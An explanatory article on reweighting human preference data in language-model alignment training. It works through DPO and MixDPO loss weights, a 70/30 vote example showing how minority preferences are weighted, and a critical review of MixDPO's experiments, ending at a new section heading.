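# Reweighting preference data without subgroup labels: learned weights and hand-set rules in alignment training

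## Preference pairs, margins and what it means to weight an example

Preference reweighting techniques train language models on human judgments and count some judgments more than others. Each judgment is usually a comparison, in which a person called an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these comparisons and adjust the model until its responses resemble the ones annotators marked. Without reweighting, every comparison counts the same, so a taste that most annotators share shapes the model more than one that few hold, and a careless judgment counts as much as a careful one.

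A developer who knows which social group each annotator belongs to can weight examples by group. Others let the training process learn the weights, or choose a formula by hand. Many preference datasets don't record who the annotators were, so methods that don't need this information are appealing. The effect of these methods on people who disagree with the majority is harder to predict, partly because a single comparison records only which response won, not why or by how much.

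### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the annotator preferred (w for winner) and the response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, like the answers in a mathematical dataset. Annotators make these judgments under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

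The usual way to allow for this is to treat each choice as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons, gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, in this field called the reward. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

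$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Each label records only which response was preferred, but fitting scores to many labels also estimates the size of the gap, because larger gaps correspond to probabilities closer to 0 or 1. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this as how ordinary preference training learns preference strength without anyone recording it. The weakness of this process is that a lopsided vote produces a large gap and an even vote a small one, whatever the reasons for the votes.

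The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a separate reward model, and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives to response $y$, and let $\beta$ be the price of drifting away from it. The language model that strikes the best bargain between reward and drift is then

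$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Divide the probability that $\pi^*$ gives a response by the probability that the reference model gives it, and call the logarithm of that ratio $g^*(x,y)$. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,g^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

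The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap that the Bradley-Terry model needs. What remains involves only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ its adjustable parameters), and the reference model. Write $g_\theta(x,y)$ for the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The margin of a pair is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

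$$m = g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l).$$

A margin of 2 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A negative margin means that training has moved the model towards the response that the annotator turned down. The model's implied probability for the recorded choice is $\sigma(\beta m)$, and the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

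$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(\beta m).$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset. $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized and how steeply the implied probability responds to the margin. Rafailov and colleagues used a default of 0.1, and all the figures below use the same value.

### The weight that DPO already gives a pair

DPO has no explicit weights, yet it does not push equally hard on every pair. The push comes from the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$,

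$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \text{so the weight is } w(m) = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make. A pair therefore gets the most weight when the model strongly favors that choice.

| Margin | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.088 |
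| −10 | 0.27 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| +20 | 0.88 | 0.012 |

The weight approaches $\beta$ as the margin falls but never exceeds it, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong is weighted at most twice as heavily as it was on the first step. As the margin rises, the weight approaches zero, and a well-fitted pair has almost no effect on training. This taper matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler objective without it, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the resulting model answered summarization prompts with the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

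On the first step, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.05. The weights diverge only as the model fits some pairs more easily than others. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) call the reference model a "data weight adjuster" because using a different reference shifts each pair's margin by a fixed amount specific to that pair, which changes the pair's weight.

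An explicit weighting scheme multiplies the loss on a pair by $c$, so the pair's weight becomes $c\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. A larger $c$ raises the margin sooner, which shrinks the built-in part, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. A weight's absolute size matters less than its size relative to the weights of other pairs, because common optimizers (Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop) rescale the overall gradient before applying it.

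### Strength, ambiguity, difficulty, noise and minority direction

A small or negative margin late in training can have different causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, groups them into factors of the data, the task and the annotator, and distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn, from random variation, which it could not. Weighting schemes fail to distinguish five properties in particular, though a designer who knew which one an example had would rarely want to weight all five the same.

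Preference strength is a property of a person, and here it means how consistently they choose one response over another. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether companies should be allowed to screen job applicants with AI, where one answer stresses efficiency and the other fairness. Suppose two annotators both prefer the fairness answer, but if asked repeatedly, one would choose it 19 times out of 20 and the other, whose preference is weak, only 11 times out of 20. If each votes once and picks fairness, their records are identical. Strength is also different from how much the outcome matters to someone, since a person might choose the tidier of two layouts every time and hardly care which one is used.

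Ambiguity is a property of the pair. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a pair in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders, and the average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.0027. Repeated human judgments would presumably split about evenly because the responses are so similar. An even split can also occur when two equally large groups hold firm, opposite views, in which case the pair is ambiguous even though nobody's preference is weak.

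How difficult a preference pair is depends on the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a pair whose prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The preferred response gives the right total, and the rejected one miscopies the numbers before adding them. Anyone who checks the arithmetic can see that the label is correct. But a model with seven billion parameters still had difficulty ranking the two responses after training on other pairs. A more capable model might rank them easily.

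Label noise occurs when a dataset records a preference incorrectly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt is "How do you study for a test efficiently?", and the dataset lists an unhelpful reply as preferred and a paragraph of workable advice as rejected. The annotator may have misclicked or misread the screen, and would probably choose the other response if asked again with time to think. Training on the recorded label teaches the model a preference that no one intended.

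A minority preference can look just like noise in the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply draws on the user's faith for comfort, and the other says that healing takes time. If most annotators prefer the secular reply, a vote for the religious one goes against the overall pattern, even though the person who cast it meant it and would make the same choice again.

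The available signals do not match these distinctions. Wang and colleagues flagged the study-advice pair because their ten reward models scored its preferred response 5.86 below its rejected one on average, but about a quarter of the training pairs in a widely used Anthropic dataset also had averages below zero. Reward models that learned mainly from secular-leaning votes would also give a negative score to a sincere vote for the religious reply. Validation loss, which Gao and colleagues use to measure difficulty, has a similar problem. The addition sum's loss is around the 60th percentile, while among the very highest losses they found pairs that looked mislabelled.

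Researchers disagree about how much annotator disagreement is error. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among labelers at OpenAI, and treat the shortfall largely as noise to clean up. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined what annotators disagreed about. In two datasets with several votes per pair, annotators diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt with two reasonable readings. In one pair, for example, the replies to a question about gold or silver necklaces as gifts were 356 and 53 words long. The breakdown of causes is rough because it comes from 50 pairs per dataset, which three of the researchers sorted by hand with only moderate agreement. Still, the result makes it hard to justify treating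 every dissenting vote as a mistake.

### Subgroup labels and why they are often missing

A subgroup label records which group the annotator of a pair belongs to, such as a country, an age band or a level of education. With these labels, a developer can compute the average loss for each group and see whether any group's loss is high. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes such labels are available, and the same prompt can appear under two groups that prefer opposite responses. Without labels, the developer has only the overall average, and a small group can have a high loss without changing that average much.

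Preference datasets often don't identify who made each comparison. Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but the released data doesn't link comparisons to annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information "hidden context", meaning that it affects annotators' choices but the model never receives it in training.

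Collecting subgroup labels costs money, and dividing the data leaves few comparisons in each part. PRISM, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, recruited 1,500 people, but the median participant contributed only 19 comparisons. For the larger Community Alignment dataset, Milli's team hired 3,603 annotators in five countries at $28 to $90 an hour. Privacy is another obstacle, because a file that links someone's religion or ethnicity to their opinions on contested questions is sensitive, and European data-protection law restricts the processing of these categories of data.

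A developer can also spend the money and clear the legal hurdles to collect customer information, but still collect the wrong kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and mark down responses about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. The company would not find the problem by grouping customers by age and country, because the disadvantaged group is defined by income, which someone would have had to think of beforehand.

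Weights act only on pairs that exist, and subgroup labels would not remove this limit. Milli's team sampled four responses at a time from 21 language models and checked whether at least one leaned towards traditional values. Averaged over the models, this happened for 15% of prompts. If annotators never see the religious reply to the grieving user, they cannot vote for it, and the data will contain no pair with that reply to weight.

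### One pair, a hundred votes

Methods can be compared on a small example in which 100 people each vote once between two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and 70 choose A and 30 choose B. Real datasets seldom look like this. In both HH and PRISM each prompt has one annotator, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that annotators typically compare a given response with another just once. A 70/30 split in the population would normally be spread across many similar prompts. Putting all the votes on one pair makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

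At least two different populations could produce these votes.

- **Shared uncertainty.** Everyone has the same weak preference. Each person, on any given occasion, picks A with probability 0.7.
- **Two camps.** Seventy people firmly prefer A and would pick it every time. Thirty firmly prefer B and would do the same.

When each person votes once, a population with shared uncertainty and one split into two camps give the same data, so no method can tell from the votes alone which one is real. (Shared uncertainty gives 70 votes for A only on average, but so do two camps if the voters are a random sample from a large population.) The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish them either. Sun and colleagues derive it from annotators who choose deterministically but differ in their biases, and note that it also follows from fixed scores and a random choice.

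Now fit DPO, supposing that training can set the margin on this pair freely, without disturbing any other pair. Let $m$ be the margin of A over B. Each vote for A contributes a loss of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. For a vote for B the roles of winner and loser swap, so the margin changes sign and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$. The total is

$$L(m) = -70\log\sigma(\beta m) - 30\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

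At the start $m$ is 0 and every vote weighs 0.05. The votes for A push with a combined force of 3.5 and those for B with 1.5, so the margin rises. As it rises, the A votes get lighter and the B votes heavier. Movement stops when the two forces are equal:

$$70\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = 30\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta m) \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(\beta m) = 0.7 \;\Rightarrow\; m = \tfrac{1}{0.1}\ln\tfrac{7}{3} \approx 8.5.$$

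At that point each of the 70 votes for A has a weight of 0.03 and each of the 30 votes for B has a weight of 0.07, so the two sides balance with a total weight of 2.1 each. The fit is the same whether the voters all share the same uncertainty or split into two camps, because the loss depends only on the vote counts.

A vote for B ends up with more than twice the weight of a vote for A, but the model still favours A. The heavier weight reflects how badly the model fits the minority, and it is just large enough to keep that fit from getting worse. Changing the balance requires an added multiplier. If each B vote counts $k$ times, the fitted probability of A becomes $70/(70+30k)$. A multiplier of 2 lowers the margin to about 1.5, and a multiplier of 7/3 lowers it to 0. A multiplier of 1/2, which a scheme might apply to the B votes if it treated them as errors, raises the margin to about 15.4.

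A model trained to a fitted probability of 0.7 can write A far more often than seven times out of ten. A margin of 8.47 multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{8.47}$, or roughly 4,800. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the trained one writes A about 4,800 times for every B. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the ratio would be 7 to 3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe reducing the votes to a majority verdict before training as standard in reward modeling. This discards the 30 votes for B, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin minimizes it.

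A real network can't set the margin for each pair independently, because all pairs share the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's vote and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset, the models separated the two responses about as decisively on pairs where annotators were divided as on pairs where they agreed. The figure of 8.5 is best read as the target set by the loss, and a trained model may well exceed it.

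Whether a strong lean towards A does harm depends on who cast the votes. If the voters all share the same uncertainty and each would pick A more often than not, they usually get the response they favour, and raising the weight of the B votes would mostly make the model serve them worse. If the voters form two camps, the 30 people who firmly prefer B almost never get it, and the same multiplier might be a reasonable remedy.

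## MixDPO: learning a distribution of preference strength

In DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting from the reference model, and also how consistently people are assumed to pick the response that the model favours. At a margin of 10, a $\beta$ of 0.1 implies that they pick it 73% of the time, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 implies more than 99%. Ordinary DPO uses one value of $\beta$ for all annotators and prompts. MixDPO, which Imai and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces that value with a probability distribution and learns the distribution's shape while training the language model.

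The method uses no subgroup labels. Its inventors claim that it "automatically downweights ambiguous or weakly expressed preferences" while preserving strong ones, and that small groups gain from this at no cost to the average. Some algebra is enough to check the claim about weights, and for ambiguous pairs it is wrong. The claim about small groups depends on how one reads the experiments. (An unrelated method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) has the same name. It sorts preference pairs by the margin between their quality scores.)

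### Mixed logit

The "mix" in MixDPO refers to mixed logit, a model from the economics of choice. Suppose an economist wants to predict whether commuters take the car or the bus. The economist multiplies each option's attributes, such as price and travel time, by coefficients, adds up the results and turns the totals into probabilities with the logistic formula that the Bradley-Terry model also uses. Plain logit uses the same coefficients for everyone, while mixed logit lets them vary over the population and predicts the probability of a choice by averaging the logit probabilities over that variation.

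Mixed logit dates from 1980 and owes much of its standing to a theorem that McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*. Under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate as closely as one likes the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximize a partly random utility. Imai and colleagues cite the theorem in support of their approach, but MixDPO is much less general. In the theorem, each function of the observed attributes has its own random coefficient, so a commuter who cares mostly about price and one who cares mostly about time can prefer different options. MixDPO has a single coefficient, $\beta$, which is always positive and multiplies a single quantity, the margin. Two annotators with different values of $\beta$ therefore agree on which response is better and differ only in how reliably they choose it.

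Imai and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they describe MixDPO as a model of how strongly raters respond to a shared notion of quality, "rather than disagreement over which dimensions constitute quality". A distribution that allowed negative $\beta$ could represent people who prefer the opposite response, but only crudely, because a person with a negative $\beta$ would disagree with the model on every prompt.

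Economists often have several choices from the same person, and this also changes what they can learn. If someone makes $T$ choices with margins $m_1, \dots, m_T$, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$\int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \sigma(\beta m_t)\Big]\, p(\beta)\, d\beta,$$

where $p(\beta)$ is the distribution of $\beta$ in the population. The same $\beta$ applies to all of that person's choices, so a person who keeps choosing the favoured option is probably someone with a high $\beta$. MixDPO takes the average separately for each pair, as if a different person had cast every vote. PRISM has several comparisons from a typical participant, and the loss makes no use of the fact that they came from one person.

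### The loss and its two versions

Write $F(m)$ for the probability of the recorded choice, averaged over the distribution of $\beta$. The MixDPO loss on one pair is

$$\ell_{\text{mix}}(m) = -\log F(m), \qquad F(m) = \int \sigma(\beta m)\, p(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

If all the probability is on one value of $\beta$, this is the DPO loss. The average must be inside the logarithm, because averaging the DPO losses themselves would give a curve of much the same shape as DPO's and remove nearly everything distinctive about MixDPO's weights.

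Imai and colleagues try two families of distributions. In the LogNormal version, $\beta = e^{\mu + s\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and training adjusts $\mu$ and $s$. Here $F$ has no exact formula, so the program draws 16 values of $\beta$ at each update and averages the 16 sigmoids. The resulting gradients are slightly biased, though the paper describes them as unbiased, because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. With 16 draws, the bias is small.

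The Gamma version has an exact answer. A Gamma distribution has a shape $k$ and a rate $\lambda$, and its mean is $k/\lambda$. Expanding the sigmoid as a series of exponentials and averaging each term gives, for a negative margin,

$$F(m) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{n+1} \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n|m|}\right)^{k},$$

and for a positive margin $F(m) = 1 - F(-m)$. The program approximates the sum with 1,000 terms. Neither version costs much: training took 1.02 times as long as DPO with the LogNormal and 1.1 times as long with the Gamma.

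Training starts from $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 16.7$ in the Gamma version and from $\mu = -2.3$ and $s = 0.6$ in the LogNormal version. The paper gives the mean of both as roughly 0.1, to match the $\beta$ of the DPO baseline. Both means are actually 0.12 (0.1 is the LogNormal's median), so each pair initially has about a fifth more influence on the model in MixDPO than in DPO.

### Which pairs lose weight

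The weight of a pair is the size of the loss's slope, which here is

$$w(m) = \frac{F'(m)}{F(m)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\beta m)\big]},$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over $\beta$. The formula is easier to read as an average of DPO weights. Each value of $\beta$ contributes its own DPO weight, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, and counts in proportion to $\sigma(\beta m)$, the probability it gives to the recorded choice. When the margin is zero, every $\beta$ gives the choice a probability of one half, and the weight is half the mean of $\beta$ however spread out the distribution is. When the margin is strongly negative, large values of $\beta$ make the recorded choice nearly impossible, so the average comes mostly from small values.

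The starting distributions give these weights:

| Margin | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | MixDPO, Gamma | MixDPO, LogNormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.098 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| +10 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| +20 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

In DPO the weight keeps rising as the model's error grows. In the Gamma version it peaks at about 0.067 near a margin of −5 and then declines, eventually in proportion to $1/|m|$. Some of the difference between the columns comes from the higher mean of $\beta$ in the Gamma version. DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.12 would give a weight of 0.110 at a margin of −20 and 0.060 at a margin of zero. Compared with that, MixDPO gives the same weight at a margin of zero and lower weights at the other margins in the table, with the largest reduction for pairs that the model contradicts.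 MixDPO gives more weight than DPO to pairs that the model already fits very well. At a margin of +40, the weight is about 0.002 in the Gamma version and about 0.001 in DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.12.

This is nearly the opposite of the claim about ambiguous preferences. A pair on which repeated votes would split evenly tends to have a margin near zero, where MixDPO's weight is close to its maximum. Such a pair weighs about seven times as much as a pair at +20, compared with about four times in DPO. The votes that lose weight relative to DPO are those with strongly negative margins. A vote can have such a margin because the annotator misclicked, the pair is difficult, or the annotator holds a view that most of the other data contradicts.

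In a sense, the method does discount weak preferences, but it infers which preferences are weak. At a margin of −20, the Gamma version's best estimate of the $\beta$ behind the vote drops from 0.12 to 0.06. It effectively treats a surprising vote as coming from someone with little preference either way. That will sometimes be right, but someone who firmly prefers the chosen response would cast the same vote and get the same low estimate.

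Learning the distribution doesn't remove the problem. It can change the mean and the spread, and with them every number in the table, but all pairs still share one distribution, so two pairs with the same margin always get the same weight. (Adaptive Preference Scaling gives each pair a scale of its own, and $\beta$-DPO adjusts $\beta$ from batch to batch.)

### The 70/30 example under MixDPO

With 70 votes for A and 30 for B, and a margin $m$ of A over B that training can set freely, the total loss is

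$$L(m) = -70 \log F(m) - 30 \log\big(1 - F(m)\big).$$

This is lowest when $F(m) = 0.7$, whatever the distribution of $\beta$. Under the starting Gamma distribution, that happens at a margin of about 7.8, compared with 8.5 under DPO. Each vote for A then has a weight of 0.028 and each vote for B a weight of 0.065, the same 3-to-7 ratio as before. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the trained one writes A about 2,500 times for every B. So the minority is no better represented than under DPO, except that the margin is slightly smaller because of the choice of starting values.

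MixDPO gives a different account of the voters, in which all hundred consider A the better response but some choose less reliably than others. The estimated $\beta$ averages 0.09 for votes for B and 0.13 for votes for A. This does little harm if everyone really shares the same uncertainty, but if the voters form two camps, the model treats the thirty people who would pick B every time as having a weak preference for A.

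The weight curve matters once the margin isn't free to settle where the votes balance. Suppose that training on similar prompts has pushed the margin on this pair up to 20, well past that point. Under DPO, the B votes pull it down with a combined force of 2.6 and the A votes push it up with 0.8. Under the Gamma version of MixDPO, the forces are 1.5 and 0.6, so the net downward pull is about half as strong. Optimizers rescale gradients, so the ratio is a safer comparison than the absolute sizes. One B vote weighs 7.4 times as much as one A vote under DPO and 5.7 times as much under MixDPO. A minority whose votes the model has overridden therefore gets somewhat less help from MixDPO than from DPO, the method it is meant to improve on.

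### The experiments

Imai and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that they expected to differ in how much people disagree.

- **PRISM** comes with the age, gender, education and employment status of its annotators. It also records the framing of each conversation. In some conversations participants could talk about anything, and in others they had to raise a matter of values or a controversy.
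- **Community Alignment**, from Milli's team, has prompts written to bring out differences along dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures. Imai and colleagues used only the English part, which presumably removes some of those differences.
- **Anthropic's HH** served as the relatively homogeneous case. The label rests on its small pool of annotators and its narrower aims, and without annotator records nobody can check it.

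The researchers trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to each model on the same dataset, then trained it with DPO or MixDPO for one pass over about 55,000 comparisons. The prompt and response together were limited to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and the prompt to 64. That is short for the conversations in PRISM, and differences that appear late in a response could not affect training.

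For the main measure, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's responses to 425 held-out prompts with those of the fine-tuned model that preference training started from. A win rate of 50% therefore means that preference training produced no overall improvement in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments.

| Dataset and model | DPO | LogNormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
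| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of 11.2 points, is the Gamma result for Pythia on PRISM. On HH, the Gamma version loses 11 points with Pythia and nearly 17 with Llama, and both losses are statistically significant. These losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that modelling strength as a distribution improves subgroup preferences "without affecting aggregate performance". The LogNormal version is safer because it matches or beats DPO in all six rows, although only its gain for Pythia on PRISM is statistically significant. On Community Alignment, the Gamma version's 47.6 is the highest score of the three Pythia models, but all three did worse than the model they started from, so training seems to have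 failed.

An appendix gives a second set of win rates, for several learning rates of the distribution's parameters, and they don't match the first set well. For Pythia on PRISM, DPO scores 58.7 instead of 51.1. The Gamma version scores 64.0 at the learning rate used for the main results, which cuts its advantage over DPO from 11.2 points to 5.3. For Pythia on HH, the LogNormal version now falls below DPO, at 65.3 against 69.6. Imai and colleagues don't explain the differences. A win rate on 425 prompts has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so sampling of the prompts wouldn't usually shift the baseline by 7.6 points. That shift is also larger than most of the gains in the first table.

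The appendix also reports results for distributions fixed at their starting values, which show how much learning contributes. For Pythia on PRISM, a fixed LogNormal scores 63.5, while a learned one scores 61.0 at the main learning rate and 65.0 at a rate ten times higher. With the Gamma, learning seems to help Pythia a great deal, from 49.7 to 64.0, but on the same dataset Llama does slightly better with a fixed Gamma (69.3) than with a learned one (68.3). The evidence that learning matters is therefore weak, and where a fixed LogNormal does well, the benefit more likely comes from the shape of the loss than from anything the method learned about the annotators.

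### Averages over people and averages over groups

Win rates don't show who gained, so the team also measured preference margins on held-out human comparisons and averaged them in two ways. A micro average counts every comparison equally, so groups with more comparisons have more influence. A macro average takes the mean within each group and then averages those means, so every group counts the same. Suppose the test set has 90 comparisons from university graduates, with a mean margin of 5, and 10 from people who left school early, with a mean margin of −2. The micro average would look healthy at 4.3, but the macro average would be only 1.5.

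With a Llama model trained by ordinary DPO, education groups with few comparisons tended to have margins below both averages on PRISM and Community Alignment. Whether or not MixDPO works, this is evidence that a single average can hide poor results for small groups. A macro average can hide them too if large gains in some groups offset a loss in another, which is why worst-group training targets only the group that the model fits worst.

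The comparison between MixDPO and DPO used Pythia on PRISM. Both versions of MixDPO had margins at least as high as DPO's in every subgroup by age, gender, education, employment and conversation framing, and both had higher average margins. The model never saw these labels in training, so at first sight the result strongly supports the method.

But margins can grow without the model learning anything new about anyone's preferences. Multiplying every margin in the example by 1.5 raises the micro average from 4.3 to 6.45 and the macro average from 1.5 to 2.25, even though no margin changes sign and the small group's mean falls from −2 to −3. When every group starts with a positive mean, the same scaling raises every group's mean, which is the pattern in the PRISM results.

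MixDPO's loss gives a specific reason to expect it to stretch margins. Suppose 95% of the votes on a pair favor the same response. To assign that response a probability of 95%, DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 needs a margin of 29, while MixDPO with its starting Gamma distribution needs 49, because the small values of $\beta$ in the mix hold the average probability down until the margin is very large. A single pass through the data probably leaves most margins well short of these targets, but MixDPO's higher targets would tend to raise average margins in any dataset where the votes on most pairs are lopsided.

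Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives another reason for caution. Changing $\beta$ alters both the margin at which the loss settles and the size of the training steps. When Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model with a plain optimizer, drift from the reference model rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased. It was close to zero at the smallest values, 0.83 per token at 0.002, and 0.54 at 0.01. Some runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in drift. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as the one Imai and colleagues used, hide part of this effect, but a difference in margins between two losses with different effective values of $\beta$ is still weak evidence of whose preferences a model has learned.

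A more informative measure would be the share of held-out pairs in each group that the model ranks the same way as the annotator, since scaling up the margins doesn't change it. Imai and colleagues report margins and win rates instead. The higher win rates on PRISM suggest that something besides the scale of the margins changed, at least for Pythia, but they rely on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, and the paper doesn't break them down by group.

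### Whether the learned spread measures disagreement

The team also claims that MixDPO can measure how varied the preferences in a dataset are. During training, the variance of the learned Gamma distribution fell quickly on HH and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. With other models and with the LogNormal version, the variance generally stayed highest on Community Alignment and tended to be lowest on HH. The team takes this as a sign that the variance of $\beta$ tracks how much people differ in the strength of their preferences.

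Economists have argued over this kind of inference for years. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that a logit model identifies only the product of the scale and the utility. If the scale doubles and the utilities halve, the predicted choices stay the same. They conclude that when a model with a random scale fits better, the improvement comes from its more flexible distribution and is not evidence that people differ in scale. They exempt studies that tie the scale to something measured, such as a respondent's characteristics or answers to further questions. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make the same point about preference training in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, where two-way choices determine a reward gap only relative to the noise.

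In the 70/30 example, halving every possible value of $\beta$ and doubling the margin leaves the fit unchanged. A real network can't adjust its margins as freely, because its parameters affect all pairs at once, so the data do constrain the distribution somewhat. But this constraint depends on how well the network's margins predict votes. A wide distribution of $\beta$ lowers the loss whenever the model is confidently wrong about a fair number of votes, which could happen because annotators have weak preferences, pairs are mislabelled, or a sizeable group firmly disagrees with the majority.

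The variance also depends on the mean. On HH both fell, and halving every value of $\beta$ cuts the variance to a quarter even though the relative differences between people stay the same. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove this effect. For a Gamma distribution this ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the learned shape $k$ would be a better summary than the variance, though it still wouldn't separate the different causes of error.

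### Missing baselines and an outside test

The original experiments compare MixDPO only with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1. The paper discusses $\beta$-DPO and Adaptive Preference Scaling, which relax the fixed $\beta$ in other ways, but doesn't test them. It also doesn't run DPO at other values of $\beta$, so it's unclear whether a different fixed value would do as well as a learned distribution. PRISM supplies subgroup labels, but the paper doesn't test a method that trains on them. Testing one would show how much of the possible gain MixDPO captures without labels.

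Khorasani and colleagues used the LogNormal version of MixDPO as one of the baselines for their own method. They trained Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters on HelpSteer3, an open collection of human preferences, and used a separate reward model to compare the responses with those of a DPO-trained model. On two sets of test prompts, MixDPO won 48.4% and 49.4% of the comparisons at the smaller size and 50.0% and 48.1% at the larger. On the older HelpSteer2 data, it won 53.6%. All five results are statistically indistinguishable from a tie. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared the larger models' responses with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo, the length-controlled win rate was 13.7% for MixDPO and 16.4% for DPO.

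These results don't settle much either. Khorasani and colleagues used a single random seed and did not retune MixDPO for the new data. Their DPO baseline had a $\beta$ of 0.05, while MixDPO started from a median of 0.1. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the distribution received only 150 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, which with their optimizer would normally move $\mu$ by no more than about 0.015 from its initial −2.3. In practice they tested a nearly fixed LogNormal, on data that may contain less conflict over values than PRISM does. They did not report results by annotator group or try the Gamma version, which had produced both the largest gain and the largest losses.

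## A separate strength for every pair, inferred or recorded

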